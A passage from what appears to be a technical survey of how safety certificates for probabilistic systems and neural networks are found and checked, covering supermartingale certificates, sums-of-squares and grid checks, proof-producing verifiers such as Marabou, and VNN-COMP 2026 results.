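An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, can do this without listing any states. Batz and colleagues also use one to search for certificates. Their program tries values for the coefficients, and the solver either confirms that the formula holds or returns a state where it fails. With all the coefficients at zero, for example, the formula fails for the last packet after nine losses, where the risk is 0.001. The program found the formula above using six such states.

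The bound is extremely loose. A given packet is lost ten times in a row with probability 10⁻³⁰, so the true risk is only about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. A formula of this simple shape can't even prove a limit of 0.8. But a slightly longer one,

(7,999,999 − sent) × 10⁻³⁰ + 0.001^(10 − fail),

passes the same test and gives 8 × 10⁻²⁴ at the start. It consists of ten linear pieces, one for each value of fail, so it would still be quick to check. The hard part is finding it.

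One formula can also cover many models. Batz and colleagues' tool found one with eight pieces that proves a bound of 0.05 for any number of packets up to 8 million and any retry limit of five or more. But some programs have no certificate made of linear pieces, and the results on compact descriptions suggest that some have no short certificate of any form.

### Combining small functions and merging states

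Many systems consist of parts that affect only their neighbours. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024) give the example of computers in a ring, where each machine's chance of working depends on its own state and that of the machine before it. They approximate the value of a state by a weighted sum of small functions, such as one for whether machine 3 works. The expected value of each function after one step depends on only a few variables, so the program can avoid listing all the states. They verified the whole method in Isabelle/HOL except for the linear-programming solver, and a verified checker checks the solver's answers.

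Their method bounds the total discounted reward, in which later events count for less, rather than the probability of ever reaching harm. The guarantee can also be weak. If err is the largest one-step error and γ is the discount factor, then once the weights have settled, the estimate is within 2γ · err/(1 − γ) of the best possible value. With γ = 0.95 and err = 0.01, this bound is 0.38.

Abstraction, which groups states and gives each group a single number, applies to risk. In the warehouse, the certificate could leave out the doors and give one number for each of the 100 positions. If only the nearest door affects the robot's next move, each position has just two cases to check, with that door open or shut. The total is 200 cases whether the warehouse has 20 doors or 50.

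Using one number for a group of states makes the bound less precise. Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of sliding into the zone if a door is open and a 0.1% chance if it is shut, and the door is open 10% of the time. Before anyone looks at the door, the risk is 0.29%, but the single number for that position must cover the open door, so it can't be below 2%. If that is too high, the proposer can split the group in two, which makes the certificate longer. *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction* (Polgreen, Brain and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that automates this refinement for models without choices of action. The algorithm divides the states into groups, writes linear inequalities that bound the risk from each group, and continues until the bounds settle whether the risk is acceptable.

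When the claim is that harm can't happen at all, interactive proofs offer another way to avoid listing states. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, extend Couillard and colleagues' method to model checking. Their solver records the operations it performs on decision diagrams, and the checker sends random challenges about this record instead of repeating the work. For n variables and a record of length ℓ, checking takes time proportional to n²ℓ. Checking took at most 3.6 seconds in their tests, where the prover had up to 15 minutes, and the chance of accepting a false answer was at most about one in four million. The record can be exponentially long in the worst case, though it is usually much shorter than the computation. iSMC gives only yes-or-no answers, so it could certify that the robot never enters the zone, but not that its probability of entering is at most 2%.

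## Continuous models, where one inequality must hold at infinitely many points

The packet program had about 80 million states, which a computer could have listed. A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so a model that uses them has infinitely many states, and no computer can list them all. The certificate therefore has to be a function of the state, and the checker has to show that the function satisfies an inequality at every point of a region.

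### Barrier functions and the bound on risk

Engineers use barrier functions for systems without randomness. A barrier function is at most 0 wherever the system can start, is above 0 at every unsafe state, and never rises from one step to the next. Its value therefore stays at or below 0, so the system can't reach an unsafe state.

Chance makes this too much to ask, because one unlucky push can raise almost any function of the state. A supermartingale certificate only has to avoid rising on average. It is a function V with three properties:

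- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
- V(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) at every safe state x, where E is the average over the random outcomes of one step.

If V has these properties, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x₀ is at most V(x₀). To prove this, imagine that the system freezes as soon as it enters an unsafe state, and let Vₙ be the value of V after n steps. V doesn't rise on average while the system moves and doesn't change once it has frozen, so E[Vₙ] ≤ V(x₀). Let pₙ be the probability that the system has entered an unsafe state by step n. In those runs Vₙ is at least 1, and in all other runs it is at least 0. Therefore

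pₙ ≤ E[Vₙ] ≤ V(x₀).

This holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The result is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Under this inequality, if a nonnegative quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most its starting value divided by λ.

The third property is the Bellman inequality from finite models, with an average over a continuous range instead of a sum. For a claim about every plan, it must again hold for every action. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, trace the rule to a 1965 paper by Harold Kushner. They also note that a suitable V always exists, because the exact risk from each state has all three properties. But the exact risk may have no usable formula, so the proposer usually has to look for a simpler function that lies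 above it.

Some systems never settle, and over unlimited time their risk may be close to 1. The same argument still bounds their risk over a limited time. If V rises by at most c per step on average, the risk within N steps is at most V(x₀) + cN.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is x metres from its dock in a corridor, and a forbidden zone begins at 10 metres. Each step changes x by a random amount w, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 1, so the robot moves half a metre toward the dock on average. It stops once x is 0 or less. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses random steps of the same kind in its tests.

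The last step can carry the robot up to 2 metres past the dock, so y = x + 2 is never negative. The function V = y/12 is 1 at the edge of the zone and falls by 1/24 per step on average. At x = 1, V is 3/12, so the risk from there is at most 25%.

Squaring this function gives a better bound. The average of w is −1/2 and the average of w² is 1, so

E[(y + w)²] = y² + 2y · (−1/2) + 1 = y² − y + 1.

This is less than y² whenever y is above 1, and y is above 2 while the robot is moving, so V = (y/12)² passes and gives a risk of at most 1/16. The table also includes higher powers and an exponential function.

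| V | Average change of V in one step | Bound on the risk from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y/12 | −(1/2)/12 | 25% |
| (y/12)² | −(x + 1)/12² | 6.25% |
| (y/12)³ | −(1.5x² + 3x + 1.25)/12³ | 1.6% |
| (y/12)⁴ | A rise of up to 0.2/12⁴ when x is below about 0.038 | None |
| e^(1.5(x − 10)) | −1.5% of V | 0.00014% |

The fourth power fails only within 4 centimetres of the dock, and only by about one part in 100,000, but that is enough to break the proof. Replacing y/12 with (x + 2.1)/12.1 repairs the proof and gives a bound of 0.43%.

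The expected values of w, w² and so on are called moments. If V and the model's steps are polynomials, the expected value in the inequality is also a polynomial, with coefficients that depend on the moments of the noise. Henzinger and colleagues use this to replace the expected value with a polynomial before starting the proof. With other functions, the checker also has to bound the expected value.

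A certificate of this kind is small. A polynomial V of degree 4 in six variables has at most 210 coefficients, which fit into 2 kilobytes. But the coefficients alone don't prove that the inequality holds, so V is more like a well-chosen induction hypothesis than a complete proof. Either the checker has to prove the inequality itself, or the proposer has to send more data.

### Sums of squares

If V and the model are polynomials, the checker has to show that some polynomial p, the average drop in V, is never negative in a region. For (y/12)³ in the corridor, leaving out the factor 12³, it has to show that

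1.5x² + 3x + 1.25 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ 0.

The first and last terms make up a sum of squares, which can't be negative, and the middle term is a positive number times x, which isn't negative in this region. That is a complete proof for infinitely many points. In general, if the inequalities g₁ ≥ 0, g₂ ≥ 0 and so on define the region, the proposer looks for an expression

p = s₀ + s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

in which every s is a sum of squares. Putinar's theorem guarantees that one exists if p is strictly positive on the region and the inequalities imply, in a suitable algebraic form, that the region is bounded. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the polynomials in it have a low degree.

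A matrix shows that a polynomial s of degree 2d is a sum of squares. Let z be the list of all products of the variables up to degree d, such as 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² for two variables and d = 2. The proposer supplies a symmetric matrix Q, the Gram matrix, with

s = zᵀQz.

If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz is at least zero for every list of numbers z, then s is never negative. For 1.5x² + 1.25, the list is (1, x), and Q has 1.25 and 1.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

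The Gram matrix Q is therefore a second certificate, and this one is easy to check because no search is involved. The checker multiplies out zᵀQz and compares the coefficients with those of s. It then runs Gaussian elimination on Q and accepts Q if every pivot (the number it divides by at each stage) is positive. The check is exact when the entries of Q are fractions, but the numerical solvers that find Q return rounded decimals, which someone must first turn into an exact solution.

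For n variables and degree 2d, the matrix has C(n + d, d) rows, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. At degree 4, it has 28 rows for 6 variables and 5,151 rows for 100. Elimination on N rows takes about N³/3 multiplications, which is roughly 7,000 for the smaller matrix and 46 billion for the larger. Even the larger check is feasible, though using exact fractions would make it much slower.

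The size of the matrix depends on the degree of V after a step, not of V alone. If V has degree 4 and the robot's next state is a quadratic function of its present one, the polynomial to check has degree 8. With 6 variables, the matrix then has 210 rows. With 100 variables, it has about 4.6 million rows and ten trillion different entries, too many to store on an ordinary machine.

For a fixed degree, the size grows only as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential growth. When Henzinger and colleagues search for certificates, the problem they give their solver also grows in proportion to a power of n, nᴰ, where D is the degree they allow for V. In their tests, D was 1 and the model was a one-dimensional random walk. Finding and proving a certificate for a probability of 99.99% took 0.35 to 172 seconds, depending on the specification.

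### Solvers with a tolerance

Many models aren't polynomial. For example, the position of a robot that turns depends on sines and cosines. Alfred Tarski showed that a program can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only polynomial inequalities, although it may take a very long time. If the statements can also use the sine function, no program can decide all of them.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, avoid this barrier by accepting a small tolerance δ. Their result covers any computable functions, as long as each variable is bounded. Given a statement φ and a positive fraction δ, an algorithm always stops and returns either "φ is true" or "a δ-strengthening of φ is false". A δ-strengthening is a version of φ in which each inequality must hold by a margin of δ.

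For a safety certificate, φ is the condition that V never rises on average, and the strengthened version requires V to always fall by at least δ. If the algorithm finds that φ is true, then φ and the bound on the risk both hold exactly. Otherwise, V falls by less than δ somewhere, so the certificate may be wrong or only close to the limit. Tolerance can therefore make a gate block a safe action but can't make it allow an unsafe one.

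In the corridor, (y/12)³ falls by at least 1.25/1,728, or about 0.0007, at every step. The algorithm must accept this function when δ = 0.0001, but may correctly accept or reject it when δ = 0.001. It can't accept (y/12)⁴ for any δ, because that function rises near the dock.

A solver that only answers "true" must itself be trusted, because it gives no proof to check. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver built on Gao and colleagues' theory. Along with its answers, dReal produces logical proofs that a theorem prover can check. Solvers like dReal largely work with boxes and ranges, as in the Kepler proof, so their proofs can still be very long when the margin is small or there are many variables.

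Polynomial solvers have the same difficulty with complicated formulas. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy tested theirs on a gambler who wins 1 with probability 0.51 and loses 1 with probability 0.49 until the money runs out. If ruin is the harm, V(x) = (49/51)ˣ is a certificate for every possible fortune x, because

0.51 · (49/51)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.49 · (49/51)ˣ⁻¹ = (49/51)ˣ.

One line of algebra covers infinitely many states and shows that a gambler who starts with 10 is ruined with probability at most 0.671. A lower bound took more work. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy got a lower bound of 0.380 with polynomials of degree 2 in 8.6 seconds, including the search, and 0.621 with degree 5 in 88 seconds. The true probability is about 0.670.

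### Checking a grid of points

A grid works for almost any function, including a neural network. The checker divides the region into cells, tests the centre of each, and uses a limit on how fast the functions can change to cover the rest of the cell. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving a distance r changes its value by at most L · r. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the average drop in V, and that drop is more than L · r at the centre, then V falls on average at every point within distance r.

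The limit on the slope is essential. With cells 10 centimetres wide in the corridor, the first centre is at x = 0.05. The function (y/12)⁴ falls on average at every centre, so a program that tested only the centres would accept it. Without the factor 12⁴, the drop at the first centre is 0.065. But the drop changes at a rate of at least 5 per metre there, so the checker would require a drop of at least 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 and reject the certificate.

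Lipschitz checks can also reject valid certificates. For y³, which is (y/12)³ without the scaling, the drop at the centre of the first cell is 1.40, and the slope of the drop reaches 33 at the far end of the corridor. If the checker uses 33 everywhere, it requires a drop of 33 × 0.05 = 1.65, so the first cell fails. Halving the cell width to 5 centimetres lowers the requirement to 0.825, and all 200 cells pass. Using a smaller slope near the dock would also have worked.

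Checking 200 cells in one dimension is quick, but the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. Cells of side 0.01 divide a unit square into 10⁴ pieces and a six-dimensional unit cube into 10¹². At one microsecond per cell, checking the cube takes about 12 days. The next table compares the number of cells with the size of a Gram matrix for the same number of variables.

| Variables | Rows, degree 4 | Rows, degree 8 | Grid cells of side 0.01 | Time at a microsecond per cell |
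|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 10 | 35 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 4 | 15 | 70 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 28 | 210 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 100 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 | 10²⁰⁰ | Out of the question |

A microsecond per cell is optimistic when V is a neural network. There is usually no formula for a network's average output over the noise, so the checker must also divide the noise's range into pieces. It finds an upper limit for V on each piece, multiplies it by the piece's probability, and adds up the results. A single cell may therefore require many evaluations of the network.

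### Neural certificates

In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks as certificates and checked them on a grid. They chose networks partly because sums of squares require a polynomial model and scale badly with the number of variables. Their certificates, called reach-avoid supermartingales, show that, with probability at least ρ, a system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state.

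V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state, so by Ville's inequality the system enters an unsafe state with probability at most 1 − ρ. Until the system reaches the target, V must also fall on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step. A nonnegative function can't keep falling like this forever, so this condition keeps the system from running forever without reaching the target, as a ranking function did in finite models.

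Training and checking alternate, much as in Batz and colleagues' search for formulas. The points where a check fails are added to the next round of training, which often changes the controller as well. In runs of at most three hours each, Žikelić and colleagues proved probabilities of 93.3% for a simple linear system with limits on its controls, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum, and 90.4% for steering around obstacles. All three tasks have only two state variables, and a risk of 7% to 10% would exceed most safety limits.

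Low risks are hard to prove with a grid because they require a steep V. If the start and the unsafe region are a distance of 1 apart, V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ) over that distance. Its slope must therefore reach at least 99 to prove a risk of 1%, and 999,999 to prove a risk of one in a million. A steeper V requires finer cells, and the number of cells grows with each dimension.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, solved much of this problem by training a network to represent the logarithm of V. To prove a risk of one in a million, the logarithm only has to climb from 0 to 13.8. For a cell of radius r, the check becomes

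ln E[e^U(next state)] < U_low − rK,

where U is the network, U_low is its lowest value in the cell, and K limits how fast U can change after a step. The improvement comes from measuring errors as a fraction of V. Near the start V is small, and an error that would be harmless near the unsafe region could be larger than V itself. In their example with ρ = 99.99%, the cells could be more than 60 times wider in each direction, so a two-dimensional grid would need about 3,600 times fewer of them.

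They also developed a quick way to calculate smaller Lipschitz constants for networks, and their checker divides only the cells that fail. If the condition already fails at the centre of a cell, a finer grid cannot help, so the checker sends the point back to the training program.

The times in this table cover both training and checking, apart from the first training of the controller.

| Work | State variables | Probability proved | Time |
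|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | 2 | 90.4–93.3% | Limit of 3 hours |
| Badings and colleagues | 2 | 99.9999% | 42–175 seconds on average |
| Badings and colleagues, triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds on average |
| Badings and colleagues, planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds on average |
| Badings and colleagues | 4 | 99.99% | Up to 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 runs |

Checking alone is faster. Badings and colleagues report that one pass of the checker typically takes around 20 seconds on a powerful graphics card, and that a run needs 3 to 10 passes. A gate that received a finished certificate would need only the last pass, but 20 seconds is still far longer than the millionths of a second that Keel takes. The certificate contains only about 34,000 numbers, but the checker spends its time on the grid, so a smaller network wouldn't necessarily help much. A planner could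 check one certificate for a whole controller in advance, but checking a new certificate before each movement would be too slow.

Solvers for real arithmetic can also check neural certificates. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a line of work in which a network is trained on samples and a solver then checks whether it satisfies the conditions everywhere. He prefers this to approximating the whole model with a finite one, because the finite one can become enormous. But Badings and colleagues note that such solvers don't scale to large networks, and that grids don't scale with the number of state variables.

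### Certificates from reinforcement learning

Recent theory extends certificates to more kinds of claims. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) cover specifications on endless behaviour, such as "if requests keep coming, answers keep coming". For models whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, they give rules under which a certificate always exists, with a bound as close to the true probability as desired. Their result does not establish how long the certificate takes to check.

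*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find a certificate using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a controller by trial and error. The program usually also learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step spent at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and is multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. The total is then at most 1/(1 − γ). The paper shows that, under suitable conditions, subtracting the value function from this maximum gives a supermartingale certificate, because the expected reward rises as the system approaches the goal.

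A training run could then produce a certificate as a by-product. But the theorem applies to the exact value function, and a learned one is only an approximation, so the checker still has to test the inequality at every state. The theorem holds for continuous models, but the experiments used small finite grid worlds, where the exact values come from solving a set of equations. These certificates show that the system meets its specification with probability 1. Showing that the risk is at most 2% would require a second function to bound the probability of harm.

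### A billion variables

A large number of variables doesn't always make a check impossible. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) analysed how hot the centre of a block gets as heat spreads through it. Their state variables are the temperatures at 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points in the block. One corner region starts at a temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, and the rest starts at 0.

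The heat equation is linear, so doubling the starting temperature doubles the temperature everywhere at every later time. Let c(t) be the temperature at the centre at time t when the corner starts at 1. If the corner starts at u, the centre has temperature u · c(t). A single simulation gives c(t), and multiplying it by 1.1, the corner's highest starting temperature, gives the highest possible temperature at the centre across infinitely many starting states. This avoids a grid over a billion variables, which would be infeasible. The maximum was 0.00877.

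The same idea works with more unknowns. In a linear system dx/dt = Ax, the state at time t is e^(At) times the starting state. In the heat problem, e^(At) is a matrix with a billion rows and columns, which is too large to store. But if the starting states vary in only i independent ways and the specification involves only o quantities, the program needs only an o × i piece of the matrix at each time. It can get that piece from i simulations of the original system or o simulations of the transposed system. In the heat problem, i and o are both 1.

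Bak and colleagues analysed a version with a million variables in 7.4 seconds. For the billion-variable version, they report 13 hours and 26 minutes in their table but about 30 hours in their text. They also analysed a 76-million-variable model of many copies of a helicopter in 79 minutes. Their program calculates the answer itself, so it needs no certificate from anyone else.

These results are weaker than a kernel's in some respects. The program checks only fixed moments, every 0.02 time units in the heat problem, so it could miss a brief violation between them. It uses floating-point numbers, and its target accuracy is about one part in a million, without a strict guarantee for every rounding error. The models are also deterministic.

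Linearity helps with chance too. Suppose the next state is Ax + w, where w is random noise that averages to zero, and take V(x) = xᵀPx for a positive semidefinite matrix P. Then

E[V(next state)] = xᵀAᵀPAx + E[wᵀPw].

The last term, c, doesn't depend on x. If P − AᵀPA is positive semidefinite, V rises by at most c per step. If V is also at least 1 on the unsafe states, the risk of reaching one within N steps is at most V(x₀) + cN. The matrix has one row for each state variable, so with 1,000 variables the checker needs a few billion multiplications. A grid over the same variables would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, even with only ten in each direction.

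## Models and controllers that contain neural networks

A linear model with 1,000 variables is feasible to check because one matrix describes it everywhere. A neural network is often linear only in pieces. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). For any fixed choice of which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ choices, and the checker may have to deal with all of them.

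A neural network can serve as the controller, which picks the actions, as the world model, or as the certificate V. If all three are networks, the checker can join them end to end. The state goes into the controller, the action goes into the world model, and the predicted state goes into V, so the value of V after one step is the output of a single larger network. Noise in the world model makes this network larger. If the noise can take ten values, computing the average of V requires ten copies of the world model and of V, with about ten times as many units.

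### An example with two units

Suppose a controller reads the robot's position x, which is between −1 and 1, and sets its speed toward the forbidden zone to

y = A − B, where A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(2x − 1).

The claim is that y is never above 0.6. The two units give four cases:

| A | B | Positions | Speed y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x from −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | x from 0 to 0.5 | x | 0.5 |
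| On | On | x from 0.5 to 1 | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

The claim is true, but going through every case is hopeless for larger networks. With 300 units, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Verifiers therefore start with bound propagation, which carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. A and B both lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. This isn't good enough, because the ranges ignore the fact that A and B depend on the same x. A better version uses straight lines. Between −1 and 1, A is never above (x + 1)/2. B is never below 0 or below 2x − 1, so it is also never below a quarter of 2x − 1. Therefore

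y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75,

which is closer but still above 0.6.

The verifier then splits on whether unit A is off or on, the step that gives branch and bound its name. If A is off, y = −B, which is at most 0. If A is on, A = x. B is at least 0 and at least 2x − 1, so it is at least their average, x − 0.5, and y is at most 0.5. Because y is below 0.6 in both branches, the verifier doesn't need to split on B.

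The record of this run is a certificate. It is a tree that splits once, on A, and has a few Farkas weights at each leaf, such as ½ and ½ for the two lower limits on B. The same kind of weights certify plans in finite models. The checker confirms that the branches cover both states of A and computes the weighted sum at each leaf.

### Violations have short certificates

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a claim of this kind is NP-complete. The idea is to turn a logical formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. The clause "a or b or c" becomes

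1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network must also rule out inputs such as 0.5. The speed y from the example can do this, because between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. The network then has an input that makes every clause 1 and every y zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks like this, which the competition's organisers use to test verifiers. The networks are built from formulas with up to 100 variables, and each has one hidden unit per clause and two per variable. The organisers know in advance which formulas have a solution, so they can tell when a verifier is wrong.

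An input that violates the claim is a short certificate that the claim is false, like the list of coin flips from a bad run. A safety certificate must show that no input violates the claim, and there may be no short certificate of that. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), by Omri Isac and colleagues, points out that polynomial-size proofs for all such cases would imply NP = coNP. If the inputs are random coin flips, the same construction makes a limit on the probability of harm as hard to check as a limit on the number of solutions of a formula.

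### Trees with thousands of leaves

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) says that verifiers give a counterexample when they report a violation, but no evidence when they report that a claim holds. The verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, and there have been several reports of them declaring unsafe networks safe.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* adds tree certificates to the verifier Marabou. Besides splits and weights, these trees contain lemmas that depend on how a ReLU works. For example, if a unit's input is never above 0, its output must be 0. No weighted sum of linear equations can show this. The checker has a fixed list of rules for lemmas, much as a proof assistant's kernel has a list of inference rules.

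Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs. Marabou reported no violation for 113 of 180 claims. The trees for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per claim, which is a tiny fraction of the possible cases. The checker rejected 77 leaves, probably because of rounding, and a more precise solver confirmed each of them in under 20 seconds. Recording the trees added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving.

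Much of a proof tree is unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts from the contradiction at each leaf, works back through the lemmas it uses, and deletes the others. The program also deletes lemmas that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. For example, if the sum at a leaf must be negative and equals −2, a lemma that lowers it by only 1 can be removed, because the sum would still be −1. The table shows averages before and after this pruning, with a proof's size measured as its number of lemmas and leaves.

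| Networks | Proof size | Solving time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 7.8 |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 14 → 2.6 |
| CORA (images) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| MaxLeaky (other kinds of unit) | 55,343 → 34,852 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
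| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 0.96 |

Before pruning, checking a CORA proof took longer on average than solving the problem. After pruning, checking was about 5 to 40 times as fast as solving. The comparison is approximate because the solving times can include time spent on claims that turned out to be false.

Even the pruned proofs are large. Every lemma and leaf has a list of weights, one for each equation, and an ACAS Xu network needs about 600 equations. An average proof therefore has room for about 32 million weights, although many of them may be zero. Without pruning, Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu claims. Deleting the unused lemmas prevented this, but 29 claims then reached the five-hour time limit.

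The cersyve networks are neural certificates for control systems, so they are the closest to what a gate would receive. They have between 65 and 198 units. If the proposer sends only the network, the gate has to run its own search, which takes about a minute and a half. If the proposer also sends the search tree, the gate needs less than three seconds. Ammann expects neural certificates to take far less effort to check than to find, and she lists branch and bound among the kinds of evidence that ARIA's tools should handle. These figures support her expectation for small networks when the tree is sent with the certificate.

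### A checker that is slower than the solver

The checking times above come from Marabou's own checker, an unverified C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues described a replacement in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024). The new checker uses exact arithmetic and is written in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant. They did not complete the full proof of its correctness until 2025.

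On 90 small problems, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to find an answer and its own checker took 0.05 seconds. The Imandra checker took 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long as Marabou's checker and 115 times as long as the search. Exact fractions cause some of the slowdown, and the way the program stores and looks up data may cause some too, so a faster exact checker is probably possible. At these speeds, though, requiring a verified checker at the gate would use up all the time the certificate was supposed to save.

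Proofs also slow down the search. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), by Yizhak Elboher and colleagues, notes that a verifier has to switch off any shortcut that its proof format can't record. The paper describes work in progress on proofs in two parts. One part shows that a smaller, simplified network satisfies the claim, and the other links that network to the original. This could shorten the tree considerably.

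### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verifiers that don't have to produce proofs are much faster. In VNN-COMP 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It found violations in 1,182 and reported that the claim held in the other 1,982. It solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas Marabou, when producing proofs, left some of the same problems unsolved after five hours. The hardware explains part of the difference, since α,β-CROWN used a graphics card and Marabou used a single processor.

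| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Claim | Average time limit | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety certificate is valid at every state | About 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice to the aircraft is acceptable | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN | 500,000–68 million | 5 | A generated image shows a car at the right distance | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
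| CORA | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input range into small boxes instead of splitting on units. Inside a small box, most units are always on or always off. Like a fine grid, this method fails when there are thousands of inputs, because it needs too many boxes.

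Each image problem covers only tiny changes to one picture, so a proof that a network recognises one photograph of a truck is no evidence about the next photograph. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems change only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they contain nonlinear operations other than ReLUs. The competition's ViT benchmark, which tests transformers that classify images, has two networks, each with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The benchmark also excludes images that a simple method could already verify, so success rates in the competition don't show how verifiers would do on typical problems.

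The 1,982 reports that a claim held came without certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe proofs for such answers as a longer-term goal. Their table of wrong answers and missing counterexamples lists one for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and none for Vibecheck, the runner-up. Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer problems than the winner, and its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. If AI can write a leading verifier that quickly, a shortage of verifiers is unlikely to limit the use of gates, but people will have even less reason to trust AI-written verifiers without checking their answers.

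### Learned world models

One set of problems in VNN-COMP 2026 combines a learned controller for a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four propellers), a learned Lyapunov function, and a learned model of how the quadrotor moves in two dimensions. In each of the 80 problems, a verifier must determine whether the stability conditions hold at every state where the Lyapunov function lies between two given values. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the problems and replaced the usual equations of motion with a small ReLU network so that verifiers wouldn't have to handle sines and cosines. A learned model can therefore be easier to check than a hand-written one, though any proof is then about the network's version of the quadrotor.

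In another set, the controller is a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can list every image the camera might take, so a second network generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Combined, the two networks have about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. The claim is that the steering stays within a margin of the value given by a simple linear formula.

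Both examples are far smaller than the learned world models that AI companies build. Genie, a Google DeepMind model that generates playable video scenes, takes whole images as input and already had 11 billion parameters in 2024. That is about 80 times as many as VGG-16 and 40 million times as many as the quadrotor problems, which have 275 parameters and six inputs. None of the 2026 competition problems involves a world model of that size. A proof about one would also need a precise definition of harm in terms of pixels or the model's internal numbers.

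Predicting further ahead makes verification harder. To cover 100 steps directly, a verifier would have to chain together 100 copies of the world model and the controller. A supermartingale certificate avoids this, but its conditions must hold at every state, not just near one starting point.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Branch and bound treats a network as a collection of units, without using any knowledge of what the network has learned to do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, explores whether an explanation of how a network works can shorten a proof about it. Their networks are one-layer transformers without the usual blocks of ReLU-like units, trained to output the largest of K input numbers. The claim to be proved is a lower bound on accuracy, so it is a claim about probability.

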